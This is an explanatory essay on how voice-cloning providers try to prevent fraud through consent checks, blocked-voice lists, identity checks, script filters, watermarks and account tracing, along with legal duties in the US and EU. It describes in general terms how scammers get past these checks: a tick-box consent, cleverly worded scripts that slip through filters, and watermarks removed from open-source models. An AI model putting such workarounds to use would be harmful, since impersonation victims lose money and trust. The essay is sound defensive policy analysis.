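The complaint is an advocacy group's request for enforcement and doesn't include a reply from Speechify. Its test results are still credible, since anyone with an account could check them, but some of its conclusions go too far. It claims that false sign-up details leave no digital trail to a real person, yet it describes cloning as a feature of paid plans that start at $19 a month. Payments usually leave a record, although the complaint alleges that customers can get around the paywall. It also infers that Speechify may not moderate content at all, because the company's policies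 rule out systematic review of what users submit. The tests show only that any filter Speechify uses missed some obvious scams.

ElevenLabs is harder to assess. In 2025, it told Consumer Reports that it already used a "voice CAPTCHA", a live check of the speaker, and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. Yet the researchers had cloned their colleague by ticking a box. Most likely, the live check applied only to some kinds of clone. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), updated in October, lists the same check but does not specify which clones require it, so customers might still be able to make some clones without it.

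### How a consent check works

In a well-designed consent check, the customer uploads a recording of the voice, and the service displays a sentence for the speaker to read into a microphone. Software checks that the words are correct and that the voice matches the uploaded recording. The service generates a new sentence for each check because a criminal may have hours of a mayor's speech but is unlikely to have the mayor saying those particular words.

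Checking that the customer's voice matches the voice to be cloned can help protect anyone, not only people on a list of famous names. If a customer submits a recording of a town's treasurer, the provider doesn't need to know who she is to detect that the voices differ.

Providers often verify the speaker's consent only for their best clones. *Alania-2*, the November 2026 description of a Turkish-language system, is unusually open about this. Its "professional" clones, which involve further training on a customer's recordings, require a live reading and a speaker match. For instant clones, which need only seconds of audio, *Alania-2* acknowledges that the user's statement of consent is the only safeguard against misuse. Speakers therefore have the least protection against the clones that criminals are likely to want, which are the fastest to make and need the least audio.

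*HeyGen Voice* (2026) says that HeyGen, which makes talking videos from a customer's likeness, requires verified consent from the person whose voice a customer clones. That person can also have the voice removed at any time. Removal helps someone who regrets agreeing, but a mayor who doesn't know a clone exists can't request it.

These checks reduce convenience and privacy for honest customers. A daughter who wants to preserve her late father's voice can't ask him to read the required sentence, and someone who has lost their speech to illness can't read it. A provider could have a person review such cases, using medical records or proof of the family's agreement, but that costs money, and impostors could forge the documents. Comparing voices also involves biometric data. *Alania-2*'s developers ask for separate consent to use this data, keep the numerical representation of the voice only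 in memory, and delete uploaded recordings seven days after training.

The check can also make mistakes. A service that requires a very close match will reject a genuine speaker who has a cold or uses a different microphone, but one that accepts a loose match may approve someone who sounds similar.

Consumer Reports also pointed out that a customer could try to pass one company's check with a clone from another company. This flaw is less serious than it seems, because a criminal whose clone is good enough to pass already has a convincing imitation and gains only better quality or more convenient software. Still, it makes a careful provider partly dependent on its competitors, which is a good reason to require the same check of every provider.

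A consent check doesn't stop a criminal who doesn't need to imitate a particular person. The fake lawyer in the New York indictment could have used a stock voice licensed by a provider from a willing actor.

### Lists of blocked voices

ElevenLabs checks the recordings customers upload against a list it calls "No Go Voices". The company says the list covers high-risk people, including public officials, political candidates and celebrities, and that it expands the list before elections.

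"Public officials" could in principle include a town treasurer, but a provider can't block her voice until it knows she exists and has a sample of it. A list of hundreds of blocked voices will cover national politicians and film stars, but not the captains in a county sheriff's office or Deborah Del Mastro's daughter.

| Voice a criminal wants | Blocked by a list of well-known people? | Blocked by a working consent check? |
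|---|---|---|
| The US secretary of state | Probably | Yes |
| A sheriff's captain | Probably not | Yes |
| A small-town mayor | Probably not | Yes |
| A private person's daughter | No | Yes |
| An invented lawyer | No | No, if the criminal uses a stock voice |

Adding everyone to the list would not solve the problem, because each new voice is another chance to block an honest customer by mistake. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, and a list contains N voices, the chance that it wrongly blocks a customer is:

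1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

With 500 voices on the list, the software would wrongly block about 0.5% of customers, and with 500,000 it would wrongly block more than 99%. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but the problem remains under more realistic assumptions. A consent check avoids this problem because it compares the customer's live voice with only one recording. A provider with a very long list would also have to keep voice samples from hundreds of thousands of people who never signed up for its service.

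Even famous people don't always get this protection. Tang and Groh cloned public figures' voices from public recordings for a listening experiment that an ethics board had approved. They may have had the cloning company's permission, so this is weak evidence about what an ordinary customer could do. *Alania-2*'s developers require consent but have no other specific policy for public figures.

Sharma and colleagues argue that this inequality extends beyond the lists. A celebrity such as Scarlett Johansson can hire lawyers and expect a platform to cooperate, while attackers have reason to prefer people with weaker legal and platform protection. Local officials fit that description, since few have a lawyer who can get a technology company to respond. Their voices are also public, and residents trust their offices.

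Blocking famous voices can also stop a satirist, or a candidate who wants to use a clone of their own voice to reach voters in another language, unless the company makes exceptions.

### Identity checks and restricted access

Consumer Reports also wanted companies to find out who their customers are. According to Senator Hassan's summary, Consumer Reports considered this and a technical consent mechanism the "bare minimum". Most of the companies it examined did little to identify their customers.

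A small fee barely discourages a criminal. If 1% of attempts succeed, a $5 fee per attempt raises the payoff needed to break even by only $500, and a criminal who reuses one account for many calls pays much less than $5 per call. Payment details are more useful after an attack, because they give investigators a name or a card to trace. Criminals can use stolen cards and false documents, but getting them takes money or effort and may expose an accomplice.

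Identity checks burden people who have good reasons to avoid them. Someone hiding from an abusive partner may want a synthetic voice without giving a company their passport, and a database of identity documents is a target for thieves. A provider could reduce the burden by requiring identification only to clone a real person's voice and letting anyone use stock voices.

Some large companies have restricted access further by choosing their customers. When OpenAI previewed its Voice Engine cloning system in March 2024, it gave only a small group of partners access. Microsoft has required customers to apply for its custom voice service and supply a recorded statement from the speaker. Google's cloud service has limited instant cloning to approved customers. The developers of *Alania-2* let customers use the system but do not release the model, so nobody can run it without the developers' controls.

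Requiring customers to apply for access probably excludes most casual criminals, but it also excludes small honest customers with no track record, such as a two-person podcast. Those turned away can go to a less selective company, so the requirement protects a company's reputation more reliably than it protects the public.

### Screening scripts for fraud

Consumer Reports recommended that platforms automatically flag and block audio containing phrases common in scams, according to Biometric Update. ElevenLabs says its automated systems look for scams, fraud, and other banned content, and can block some of it before the software generates any audio.

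Script filtering should work best on complete scripts like the ones Speechify accepted. The gift-card script names a boss, a secret meeting and a request for photographs of the codes, and few honest customers would need all of that in a cloned voice. Filtering should work badly on the distress scam, because the supposed daughter in the Del Mastro call only cried and apologized, and blocking the words "I'm sorry" would make the software useless.

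Live voice conversion has no script to screen. The provider would have to either transcribe what the customer says and decide within a fraction of a second whether to interrupt, or review the conversation after the victim has sent the money.

Wording can also hide a scam. The Washington Times (2025) describes a letter in which US senators praised OpenAI for prohibiting the use of its programs for scams but warned that scammers use clever phrasing to get around such rules. A stricter filter would catch more scams, but it would also block crime novels, lessons on fraud prevention and genuine payment reminders. A delivery company's real request for a fee may be worded almost the same as a fake one.

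A provider could reduce its filter's mistakes by making the filter stricter for voices without verified consent. A novelist could then narrate a kidnapping in her own verified voice without trouble, while a customer who uploads a stranger's voice and types a plea for bail would have to wait for human review.

### Watermarks and tools that identify a provider's audio

A provider that fails to prevent a harmful voice clone may still be able to identify it. In June 2026, ElevenLabs adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). The company offers a free detector for the watermark and, since 2023, has also offered a classifier that estimates whether its software produced a recording.

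The company also told Consumer Reports that it was adding signed metadata, a tamper-evident record of a file's origin that follows the standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. The metadata travels with the file, so it can help a news website check where an audio clip came from. It doesn't help with phone calls, because when a criminal plays the file over the phone, the person who answers receives only the sound.

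A watermark is part of the sound, so it has a better chance of reaching the listener. Phone compression may damage it, and ElevenLabs doesn't say how often its detector finds the mark after a call. Even if the watermark survived, it wouldn't warn the treasurer in the invented town, because her phone doesn't check for it. She would have to record the call and upload it, and calling back would be quicker.

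Tools that detect cloned audio are more useful for voicemails, such as the one in Wake County that imitated a former deputy. Investigators could upload that recording, and a positive result would be much better evidence of a clone than a colleague's opinion of the voice.

A negative result from a provider's own detection tool is only weak evidence that a recording is real, because another company's software, or software on a private computer, could have made a clone that the tool doesn't detect. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a voicemail contains a clone. Suppose also that the provider makes 30% of the clones that criminals use, and that its tool catches 90% of those and never flags a real voice. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a clone falls only to about 42%.

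Most customers will never notice a watermark, but it could be a nuisance for someone who speaks through a clone of their old voice if banks or phone companies began to treat every watermarked call as suspicious. *Alania-2* describes a system that labels its responses as AI-generated but does not yet watermark the audio.

### Tracing accounts and working with the police

ElevenLabs says it can trace generated audio to the account that created it and that it takes action against customers who break its rules. Tracing can give investigators a lead from a voicemail if the victim kept the recording, the criminal used ElevenLabs, and the account details point to a real person. To make tracing possible, companies have to keep records of what customers generate, which reduces the privacy of lawful users.

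Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED asking for figures that would show whether their safeguards work, including how many users they have banned for scams, how many attempts at cloning without consent they detected, and how many of those they caught only after the clone had been made. Hassan also asked ElevenLabs what share of attempts to clone a blocked voice it stops, and when it reports customers to the police.

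ElevenLabs responded in general terms. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson citing "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on public figures and automated and human reviews. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios. ElevenLabs' October account of its safeguards contains none of the numbers Hassan wanted.

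Without enforcement figures, it is impossible to tell a voice-cloning company that stops 95% of bad clones from one that stops 5%. Even a large number of bans would be ambiguous, since the company might catch most criminals or attract many of them. The share of known bad clones that a company caught before anyone used them would be more informative, although it would leave out clones that nobody reported.

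### Models that anyone can download

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that a criminal can clone a voice without a provider. Sharma and colleagues note that recent open-source models offer state-of-the-art quality and run on a person's own computer. Developers may include a watermark or a consent check, but a user with the code can remove them. There is also no provider to screen scripts or ban accounts.

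Good evidence supports the objection. Hassan's letters quote the security company NCC Group, which found in 2025 that tools for real-time voice cloning were accessible to people with "limited technical and financial means". In the listening experiments described earlier, people recognized clones from one open-source program about as often as those from ElevenLabs, although the researchers gave the open-source program far more audio to learn from.

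Claburn reports that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, accepts that open-source tools complicate matters but still thinks it is worth pressing companies to improve. The argument is that many criminals are lazy, unskilled or in a hurry, and some will give up if companies make their tools harder to misuse.

Attackers blocked by a provider's checks should be more likely to give up if they plan few attacks. Suppose an attempt costs $50 with a commercial service, and switching to private software adds a one-time setup cost of $1,000 in time and equipment. Someone planning a single fraud would then pay $1,050. With a 1% chance of success, the fraud would make sense only if more than $105,000 were at stake, compared with $5,000 before. A gang making 1,000 calls would pay only $51 a call, so its threshold would rise to just $5,100. The checks should therefore discourage a colleague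 with a grudge or a first-time fraudster much more than an organized group. The group's advantage would shrink if someone sold ready-made private software, since each buyer would avoid most of the setup cost.

Whoever made the 2024 robocalls in President Biden's voice used ElevenLabs, which was easier than using the open-source cloning software that already existed. Better checks might have stopped that person or only delayed them briefly.

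Most cases provide no evidence either way, because nobody has identified the software. Hassan's letters describe a New York man who went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families in a grandparent scam. Victims believed that AI had copied their relatives' voices, but the letters don't name a cloning service. If police routinely recorded the tools they found on suspects' devices, those records could show whether criminals rely on commercial services and whether they switch to private software when a service tightens its rules.

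Some criminals will probably switch to providers with weaker checks, as scammers in Britain did when they moved money through payment companies that did not check names. But a safeguard can be worth having even if most criminals get around it. A consent check takes an honest customer perhaps a minute, so it doesn't have to prevent many thefts to be worthwhile. Expensive or intrusive measures, such as storing every customer's passport, need much better evidence that they work.

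### Legal duties in December 2026

American law punishes the impostor more clearly than the company that supplied the cloned voice. The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers. It covers a caller who pretends to be a mayor, sheriff or chief executive, but not one who pretends to be someone's daughter.

The FTC proposed an extension in 2024 that would close this gap by covering the impersonation of individuals. It would also make it illegal to provide goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) urged the agency to finalize the rule. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* called on the FTC to "recommence work", which suggests the proposal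 had stalled. The FTC doesn't appear to have finalized it since.

Even if it did, much would depend on how "reason to know" was interpreted. A company that ignored repeated reports about one customer would clearly have reason to know. It is less clear whether a company has reason to know about a fraud merely because it lets anyone clone a voice by ticking a box.

The Speechify complaint relies instead on the FTC Act's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It argues that the missing checks are unfair to the people whose voices customers clone, who never deal with the company and can't protect themselves. It also argues that a script-reading step is deceptive when it looks like a safeguard but verifies nothing. The unfairness argument fits the harm better, and it would also cover a company with no check at all, which this deception argument would not.

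Speechify might defend itself with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The Consumer Federation of America argues in its complaint that a cloning service does more than host audio because it helps create it. This argument is reasonable, since the customer supplies a sample and some text and the company's software produces the speech, but it is not a court ruling.

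State laws add some duties. Public Citizen's complaint cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people from strangers who clone their voice and profit from it, and the digital forgery laws of Pennsylvania and Washington State. These laws give victims and prosecutors more options after misuse occurs, but they don't create a national requirement for consent checks. Sharma and colleagues list several federal bills, including the No FAKES Act, which would ban unauthorized digital replicas of a person and provide a way to have them removed.

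Many of the remaining safeguards are voluntary. In a 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Warner described industry pledges and a "patchwork of state laws" as among the few meaningful protections against manipulated media before the midterm elections. A company can abandon its pledge if it starts losing customers to a competitor that hasn't made one.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. People who use AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions. The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marking, so the deadline for an older cloning service depends on the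 final form of that amendment.

The marking duty also covers open-source systems, which the act exempts from many of its other rules. That should lead more developers to include watermarks by default, but it can't stop a criminal from removing one. The duty also doesn't require providers to check that the speaker agreed, so a company could clone a mayor's voice without the mayor's knowledge and still comply by watermarking the audio.

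Recent U.S. federal action has focused on enforcement. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported on November 6 that the new group would coordinate the department's AI-related prosecutions and civil suits. It would also be the department's chief contact for the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body. Civil cases could in principle target suppliers as well as scammers, but the task force can't create new legal duties.

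Two weeks later, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security announced the Threat Disruption Center, which will sort victims' complaints, map criminal networks and give private organizations that work with victims a direct channel to investigators. The center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and identified 101 new fraud networks, according to *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026). On November 24, the Justice Department (2026) said that its prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases since a March executive order on scams. These totals cover all kinds of online fraud, and neither announcement includes a count of cases involving a cloned voice.
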